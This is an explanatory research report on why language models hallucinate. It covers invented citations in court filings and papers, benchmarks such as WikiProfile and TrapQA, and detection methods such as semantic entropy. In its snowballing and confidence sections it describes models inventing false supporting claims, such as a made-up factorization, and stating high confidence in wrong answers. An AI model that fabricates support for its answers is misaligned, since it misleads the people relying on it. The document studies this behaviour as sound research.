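Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they asked for more references. With Mistral Small, 53% of titles were correct when they asked for five references and 34% when they asked for 15. At those rates, the ten extra references added about 2.5 correct titles and 7.5 wrong ones.

Length alone may not be responsible. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, which suggests that models start with the works they recall best and then run out of them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for the same obscure paper on its own and at the end of a long list. The effect of volume also varies between systems. OpenAI's deep research agent cited about 41 web addresses per question, more than any of the ordinary search models in the same comparison, yet its rate of hallucinated addresses was among the lowest.

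### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, has since compiled *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. The database excludes mere allegations, apart from some cases that Charlotin included as a judgment call, and doesn't try to track every fake citation.

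Published counts differ mainly because the database is growing so quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 decisions from 35 countries by June 2026. The company Vaquill checked the database on 12 October 2026 and found 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States.

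These totals count decisions, not false citations, of which one filing can contain several. The entries include invented quotations and out-of-date advice as well as invented cases. Some invented opinions carry the names of real judges, much as the computing education reference carried the names of real researchers.

The database grew by about 53 decisions a month in 2025 and about 157 a month between then and October 2026, if all the additions were new. That doesn't mean that models became three times as likely to invent a case. The number of recorded decisions depends on several things at once:

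recorded decisions = filings written with AI × share containing an invented case × share the filer fails to correct × share that a court writes about and the database picks up

If three times as many filings used AI, the share of them containing an invented case halved, and courts and contributors caught twice the share of those filings, the count would still triple (3 × 0.5 × 2). Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many filings used AI. The decisions do show that invented cases get past the lawyers and litigants who file them, even though a case is easy to look up.

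### Invented references in published papers

Fabrication rates are easier to estimate for research papers, because researchers can count all the references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in large databases and then in Google Scholar.

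Some titles had no match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors or missing records. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the rate before 2023 as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models:

estimated invented share = unmatched share now − baseline unmatched share

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Projected to the end of the year, the excess came to about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method can't identify which unmatched references are invented. It also misses false references with real titles, including the one from computing education, so the true number of false references is probably higher.

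The evidence linking the rise to language models is indirect but fairly strong. The rise came after chatbots spread, and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references, which fits authors accepting a mixture of real and invented suggestions. Identifiable researchers named in invented references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real ones. Models seem to fill the author field with well-known names, as in the computing education reference.

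*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. That is about one in 24,000, far below Zhao and colleagues' figure of about one in 370 for PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues used a stricter method, checking only references with a DOI or PubMed number and counting individual fabrications instead of estimating an excess. Their count also spans several years, while Zhao and colleagues' figure is for a single month near the peak.

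In audits of single fields, researchers usually confirm each case by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. The number of hallucinated references at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

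Published errors may also differ from the errors that models make. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were total fabrications, whereas Naser put only 6% of unconfirmed references in that category. The two analyses differ in their definitions and in how their references were selected. Slightly wrong references may be underrepresented in Ansari's sample because authors correct them when they look them up and auditors overlook some that remain.

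Even Zhao and colleagues' denominator is unsuitable for judging a model, because it includes references that people found themselves. If models had suggested 5% of arXiv's references, an invented share of 0.39% would mean that about 8% of the models' suggestions were false, and if they had suggested only 1%, the false share would be 39%.

### The errors nobody catches

Records of use also leave out errors that nobody notices. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Asking another model to check references is unreliable. In *GhostCite*, models judged whether references were valid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing.

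Readers often lack the knowledge to notice a mistake. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a 2018 study. The summary gave the date as 2019 and included a false finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems from community workshops and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth noticed the errors because he had written the paper. Claude either filled a gap in its memory with a plausible number or had the text and departed from it.

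The style of an answer can make people less likely to check it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. A fluent false answer is therefore less likely than an awkward one to be recorded as an error.

Deliberate testing avoids some of these problems, because the testers know the prompts and check every reply. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old rules or figures as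 current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK.

Those faults come from outdated knowledge and missing qualifications, not from a half-remembered document. Twenty-two chosen questions can show whether an answer changes from day to day, which a court decision or published bibliography can't, but they can't give an error rate for everything people ask.

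### Is reconstruction a separate cause?

The case for treating reconstruction as a separate cause depends on references that are partly correct. When a model gives a real title with the wrong authors, a failure to learn the paper doesn't fully explain the error. Kalai and Vempala's theory doesn't predict such errors either.

But a reference contains several facts. A model can store a paper's title but not its authors, which is a knowledge gap, or it can store both and fail to recall the authors. Either fault would produce the reference from computing education. Errors also become more common for obscure topics and recent works, as they do for ordinary questions about rare facts.

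The task makes these faults more common and easier to see. A reference requires many exact details, and its familiar format makes it easy for the model to generate a plausible version of each one. A prompt that asks for 20 references also makes the model less likely to stop at the eight it can recall correctly. Reconstruction is therefore better understood as a task that exposes gaps in knowledge and failures of recall, and makes the model more likely to guess when they occur.

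This view would be weakened if a model could reliably give a paper's authors and every other detail when asked for each separately, but still got them wrong when writing the full reference. Assembling the reference would then itself be causing errors. Linardon, Naser and Chen and colleagues compared finished references with databases and didn't ask the models for the missing details separately, so their results can't show for how many of the false references the model had stored a fact that it failed to give.

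## Tests that separate missing knowledge from failed recall and failed reasoning

One wrong answer can come from a knowledge gap, a recall failure or a reasoning failure, as we saw with the question about the band at the Boardwalk club. To tell these apart, researchers use a paired test. They ask the model for each needed fact separately, in a fresh conversation, and then ask the full question. If the model reliably gives every fact but still gets the full question wrong, the fault is in how it uses them. If it can't give one of the facts, researchers try other wordings to find out whether the model has stored it.

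Missing knowledge, failed recall and failed reasoning are fairly easy to tell apart when the memory sits outside the model. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that save notes from past conversations, and gave a grader every saved note to read. The grader could check whether a note existed and kept the important details, whether the system fetched it, and whether the model used it. Nobody can read a model's parameters this way, so researchers have to infer what it has stored from its behaviour, and the result depends on which behaviour they accept as evidence.

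### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues, who posed the Boardwalk question, built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions for each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name, or read the same passage and then name the bassist |
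| Direct knowledge | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money, asked in the article's wording and in everyday wording |
| Reversed knowledge | 2 | Name the band that Paterson formed, asked in both wordings |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions again, with four options each |

The researchers collected eight replies to every question from 13 models, with thinking on and with it off, which came to more than four million replies. They graded each question by

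g = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A model counts as having stored a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, with thinking off. It counts as knowing the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The formula excludes abstentions and partly correct replies, but these made up less than 5% of replies, perhaps because the prompt asked for only a short answer. The failures are therefore mostly false answers rather than refusals.

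| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled, even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 18% | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 29% | 4% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |

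GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts according to the paper's results section (25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5), although its introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

With thinking on, about three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still couldn't answer correctly were facts it had stored. The proportions were reversed for the smallest Gemma model, which failed mostly because it hadn't stored the facts. Larger Gemma models stored far more facts, but the share of facts they had stored and couldn't recall also grew.

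### Does the scoring create the gap?

A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four of the others. That rule would produce a gap between "stored" and "known" even if the Wikipedia passage made nothing easier. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently. It would count as having stored 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²) and as knowing only 41% of them (0.8⁴). Real results aren't independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. The example therefore exaggerates the rule's effect, but the rule must still account for some of the gap.

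That can't explain the whole gap between storing facts and recalling them. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so that practically every reply had to be right, the strongest models still counted as having stored nearly all the facts. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for only 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so it failed on about 17% of them even without counting the reversed questions. The fairest comparison in the benchmark would be between the direct question alone and the same question with the passage, because they differ in little else and each needs only one success.

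The passage may also let a model infer an answer that it never stored. It is typically about 100 words long and narrows the possibilities considerably. The researchers chose answers that should be hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed a storage question for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But a stronger model guesses better. Researchers could measure this by writing similar passages about events after the model's training and counting how many it completes correctly. Inference probably matters little for a name like Bobby Paterson and more for an answer with few candidates, such as a city.

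Models are also more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia than from most other sources, because developers very likely include it in their training text and other websites repeat much of it. A model that has stored 98% of these facts could still have stored very few of the birthdays, court cases and minor papers that it gets wrong elsewhere.

### Facts that work in one direction

In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures were on facts where the model passed the direct questions and failed only the reversed ones.

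Language models can fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people. After training on statements that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. If the training statements put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. More paraphrases, larger models and different training settings didn't help.

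They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time. It could name the celebrity from the parent for only 33% of the pairs it had got right, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name came first in the training text. GPT-4 could reverse the fact when the prompt contained it, so the model didn't lack the logic.

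Later work attributed part of the problem to training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

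Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that the models store the link in both directions and fail only to produce the answer. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. This result shows that the models store the fact, but not that they store it in both directions. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether Paterson formed it, which needs only the direct link.

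The same explanation could account for why thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine percentage points to two. A model that writes out candidate bands before it answers can test each one in the direction it has learned.

### Rare facts on full shelves

Kandpal and others had shown that models do worse on facts that appear less often, and they usually took this to mean that the models hadn't learned those facts. WikiProfile splits the effect in two. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

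| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored and recalled (product of the two) | 84.2% | 59.8% |

The overall gap between popular and rare facts is about 24 percentage points. If Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. If the model had instead recalled rare facts as well as popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by about 20 points. A fact's rarity therefore mostly affects whether this model can recall it. Thinking also improved recall more for rare facts (20.1 points) than for popular ones (11.3 points).

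The older explanation still holds for weaker models. In the three smallest Gemma models, failed recall was not the larger part of the gap. The models that Kandpal and Mallen tested in 2022 probably also lacked many of the facts. Their errors on rare facts could have different causes from Gemini 3 Pro's, even if the accuracy scores were similar.

Page views measure how many people read about a subject, which is only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training. Every fact in WikiProfile appeared at least once in a source that developers favour. The statistical bound that Kalai and colleagues derived from facts seen once concerns facts that never appeared in training. WikiProfile has few of those, so its results don't contradict the bound. But they do limit what we can conclude from an ordinary wrong answer about something obscure. A developer who responds by adding training text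 may be adding a fact that the model already has.

### TrapQA

A model may also recall a fact when asked for it and then fail to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Hu, Tong and colleagues, introduces TrapQA, which tests for this. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The researchers took the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and kept the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by a detail that rules one out.

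In one question, the model must choose which of two physicists, Albert Einstein or Edward Witten, fits a description, with no other information. The description is of a prominent theoretical physicist who gave a certain honorary lecture and belonged to the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model two probe questions: "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten.

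With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low thinking setting, the results were as follows.

| Probes answered correctly | Questions | Wrong choices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,233 | 424 | 18.99% |
| One | 667 | 266 | 39.88% |
| Neither | 25 | 9 | 36.00% |
| Total | 2,925 | 699 | 23.90% |

Claude answered both probes correctly for 76.34% of the questions (2,233 / 2,925). It chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those (424 / 2,233), and these errors make up 60.66% of its 699 errors. Claude therefore appears to have had the facts it needed for most of the questions it got wrong.

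#### Correcting for lucky guesses

The probes are yes-or-no questions, though, and a model can get those right by luck. The right answer is "yes" for one scientist and "no" for the other. If Claude knows one fact and tosses a coin for the other, it gets both right half the time and one right half the time. If it tosses a coin for both, it gets both, one or neither right in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. In each case, the guesses cancel out when we subtract the middle row of the table from the top row and add the bottom row:

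questions with both facts known = 2,233 − 667 + 25 = 1,591

errors with both facts known = 424 − 266 + 9 = 167

By this estimate, Claude knew both facts in 24% of its errors (167 / 699), not 61%. Hu and colleagues don't make this correction, but we can make it for all eight settings from their counts.

| Model | Thinking | Errors | Both probes right | Both facts known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
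| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 699 | 61% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 182 | 36% | none |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 1,089 | 55% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 309 | 45% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 344 | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 300 | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 73 | 78% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 92 | 80% | 61% |

The correction assumes that every unknown answer is a fair coin toss, and that luck on a probe has no bearing on the main question. It sometimes overcorrects, and for Claude with high thinking it gives an impossible negative number. With low thinking, when Claude got just one probe right, it had said "no" to both 73% of the time, so its guesses may lean towards "no". Allowing for any fixed lean towards "no" raises the estimate from 24% to only about 30%. Some wrong probe answers will also be firm mistakes rather than guesses, which don't come with a matching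 number of lucky correct answers. If none of the wrong answers were guesses, the original 61% would stand.

A model doesn't need both facts, either, since knowing that Einstein won the prize is enough to rule him out. Some of the errors made when the model knew only one fact are therefore also failures to use what it knew, and the corrected figures leave these out.

The results for Gemini are the most robust. It answered both probes correctly on more than 97% of the questions, which leaves little room for lucky guesses, and most of its errors remain after the correction. But those errors amount to only 41 and 56 questions, and Gemini was used to help write the test. Better probes would resolve more of the uncertainty than further calculation. For example, researchers could ask which major prizes Einstein won and repeat the question several times.

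#### What the wrong choices show

Hu and colleagues also ran the questions with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Claude's errors on the low setting fell from 699 to 5, and there were none in six of the eight settings. The models could compare two scientists when given the facts. Without the profiles, they failed to bring the decisive fact to mind while reading a description that fitted both people. On the definitions used here, this is a reasoning failure, because the models can state the facts separately but don't apply them, although the mechanism looks more like a recall failure in the middle of a task.

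Claude on the low setting erred on 17% of the questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which made up 61% of the set, and on 34% of the rest. This suggests that the models weren't just picking the better-known scientist. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut relies on particular associations, such as a scientist's link to a prize or a university. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't measure how common those associations were in the training text.

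TrapQA forces a choice between two names, so a model that can't decide still has to give one. A wrong choice shows that the model didn't use the fact, but not that it would have given the wrong name if it could have said "I'm not sure". If all of Claude's 424 errors had been random guesses, it would also have guessed right about 424 times. But the models stated fairly high confidence in their wrong choices, averaging 62 out of 100 for Claude on the low setting and 84 for GPT-5.2.

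The other part of TrapQA puts the decisive information in the prompt. It is based on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices of this sort, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking 36.4%. The questions are designed as traps, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, which makes them cleaner evidence of failed reasoning than the errors about scientists.

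### Errors that grow out of earlier errors

A reasoning failure can also create new false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions that take several steps to answer. One was whether 9677 is prime, which it is. GPT-4 said it was not and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

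The researchers wrote 1,500 such questions, divided equally among primes, US senators and connecting flights, with the flights listed in the prompt. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any working. GPT-3.5 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly. The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. When the researchers put those claims to them in a new conversation, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

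These checks have the same weakness as TrapQA's probes. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Still, the made-up factors are hard to explain as gaps in knowledge, since the model could have worked them out. A better explanation is that the model had already answered "no" and then generated text to fit that answer.

Prompting the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. They got all the senator questions right, at least 90% of the primes and at least 70% of the flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning, such as counting three flights out of a city that has two, led to another.

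#### Two facts in one step

Later studies have looked at questions that join two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of linked facts. The models answered nearly every single-fact question correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions on the first wording. They often gave the intermediate fact instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

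Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that writing out the steps can narrow it, which makes sense if the model struggles to do both lookups at once. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that a model may find the middle fact, here Denmark, but not use it in the later stages of its computation.

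Making models larger helps only slowly if they have to answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and tested them on very simple two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest models reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over random guessing when 500 tokens of background text came with the question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people, it almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

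*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects to most tests of this kind because one correct reply to a single-fact question doesn't prove that the model can produce the fact reliably. The model might produce it seven times in ten when asked directly, and less often in the middle of a longer question. The paper therefore counts an error as a failure of composition only after the model has passed two checks, one on the separate facts and one on matching sub-questions. TrapQA's single yes-or-no probes would not meet that standard.

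### When thinking helps recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that thinking helps models answer questions that ask for a single fact, as well as questions that have several steps. They used three models that can run with thinking on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. About 90% of their SimpleQA questions asked for a single fact, and the gains on those were no smaller than on the more complex ones.

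Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra tokens, whatever their content, because each one gives the model another round of computation before it answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off and about 28% with real thinking. Past about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

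The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers took the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a prompt with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain from thinking when the model was allowed many attempts. For example, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length. This example doesn't test recall alone, because the list also removes the need to count the kings.

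*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts. They recall more when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training can also improve their recall.

The effect of thinking also depends on whether a model was trained to do it. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight replies. The Gemma models think only because the prompt tells them to, and thinking made them more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to give the right answer consistently. Thinking may therefore not help a Gemma user who asks only once.

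#### When it produces a longer false answer

Thinking helps much less when the model hasn't stored the fact. In WikiProfile, it recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model hadn't stored. The model can still write just as much reasoning before a wrong answer, and a reader may take that reasoning as a sign of care.

A model's thinking can also contain errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini's thinking with a search tool. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the attempts with only true facts in the thinking ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On a simpler set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and a smaller difference remained. However, they didn't insert false facts to test their effect. A false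 fact in the thinking may cause the wrong answer, or the attempt may have been going badly from the start and produced both.

Thinking can also lead a model to miss a problem in the question. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two thinking models accepted a faulty definition that at least one model without thinking had rejected. One definition of a backup component left out the condition that it starts when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 supplied the missing condition in its thinking, so it had the knowledge to spot the fault, but it still judged the definition correct as written. The researchers chose these cases because the thinking models had failed, so they don't show that thinking makes such errors more common overall. They are consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training models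 to reason made them abstain less when a question lacked necessary information.

TrapQA shows that the effect of more thinking varies widely between models. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly from 2.5% to 3.2%. Thinking is most likely to help when the model has stored the fact, has learned to search for it, and gets the early steps right. Users usually can't tell whether any of these conditions holds.

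### What each cause predicts

The tests above suggest a way to diagnose a single false answer by changing one thing at a time and asking again. The table shows what we should expect from each cause. It assumes we ask each version several times, since one reply may be luck.

| Change | Knowledge gap | Recall failure | Reasoning failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add related context that doesn't contain the answer | Little change, apart from better guesses | Often corrects the answer | Little change, unless the context points to the step that went wrong |
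| Rephrase or reverse the question | Still wrong, though the wrong answer may vary | Right in some forms and wrong in others | Still wrong if the same facts need combining |
| Ask for each fact separately | At least one fact is wrong however the question is put | The fact appears in some contexts but not in others | Every fact is reliably right |
| Allow more thinking | Little gain, and perhaps a longer false answer | Often corrects the answer | Often corrects it, unless an early mistake carries through |
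| Supply the facts in the prompt | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer | Still wrong |

Supplying the facts can't separate a knowledge gap from a recall failure, because it fixes both. Tests can also point to different causes for the same error. When Claude answers both of TrapQA's probes correctly, it sometimes still chooses the wrong scientist, then chooses correctly with the profiles in the prompt. The correct probe answers suggest that reasoning failed, but the improvement with the profiles suggests that recall failed.

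## Signals of ignorance and error in repeated answers and internal states

Paired tests such as TrapQA's probes work only if someone already knows the right answer and can write further questions about it. Chatbot users usually can't do this. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that don't require a reference answer, either in how much the answer changes when the model answers the same question again, or in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer.

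### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied it to the meanings of a model's answers:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgment.
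3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, for example from its share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club:

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | "Oasis", "It was Oasis" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
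| Pulp | "Pulp", "The band was Pulp" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Blur | "Blur" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.90. It would be zero if they all had the same meaning, and about 2.30 (ln 10) if each had a different meaning. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded sentences would also score 2.30 even if they all named Oasis.

The table uses simple counts, which can be used when a model's token probabilities are unavailable. The full method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found the two versions performed similarly.

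Researchers usually score such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across five question sets and six open models, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.69.

Some of those mistakes come from how the method groups answers by meaning. When asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

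Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers then reflected doubt about a particular claim rather than a change of topic. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

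### What repeated answers can't show

Semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, as Farquhar acknowledged in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024). It is zero for a model that answers "Pulp" ten times and also for one that answers "Oasis" ten times. Even if each draw has only a 95% chance of producing "Pulp", all ten will agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used also misses consistent mistakes.

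This may matter more for larger models, since repeated errors made up a growing share of the mistakes that Tan and colleagues collected. Farquhar and colleagues saw no decline in detection as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.81, but all of those models date from 2023.

High entropy is hard to interpret too. The question about the first Harry Potter film has two valid dates, so a model that alternates between them would look uncertain without ever being wrong. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate this kind of uncertainty from missing information. They attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge, but in their opening example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. A model that often gives the right variant may well have stored it, in which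 case the errors come from unreliable recall.

Rewording the question can expose some errors that repetition misses. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined answers to several paraphrases, and their method outperformed strong earlier ones on two question sets. If a model always answers "Oasis" to one wording and "Pulp" to another, each set of answers has zero entropy, but the combined set has an entropy of 0.69, although this doesn't identify which band is right.

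In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid generating ten answers by using the token probabilities from a single one. They measured the entropy at each token and combined the average and the maximum into one score. Across eight benchmarks and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need many samples. At least on those benchmarks, the token probabilities of one answer therefore seem to contain much of the information in repeated answers.

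Some adaptations introduce new blind spots. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version for checking single claims. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they support, contradict or don't address the claim, and computes the entropy across the three groups. If all 25 contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, so the claim would look safe based on the score alone.

### Asking the model to judge itself

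In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could estimate their own accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues describe two methods from that study. In P(True), researchers show the model several of its own sampled answers and ask whether one of them is true. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "True". In P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", researchers fine-tune the model to predict from the question whether it will answer correctly.

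Farquhar and colleagues used P(True) and a substitute for P(IK) as baselines. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70. The substitute, a small classifier trained on the model's final activations, scored 0.69. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its score may understate how well it works on current models.

A model's stated confidence can be much less informative. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, whether it was sure it knew various people, films, cities and songs. It leaned towards "Yes" even for the ones it had got every fact wrong about. The researchers found a more useful signal in the model's activations.

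### A signal that a name is familiar

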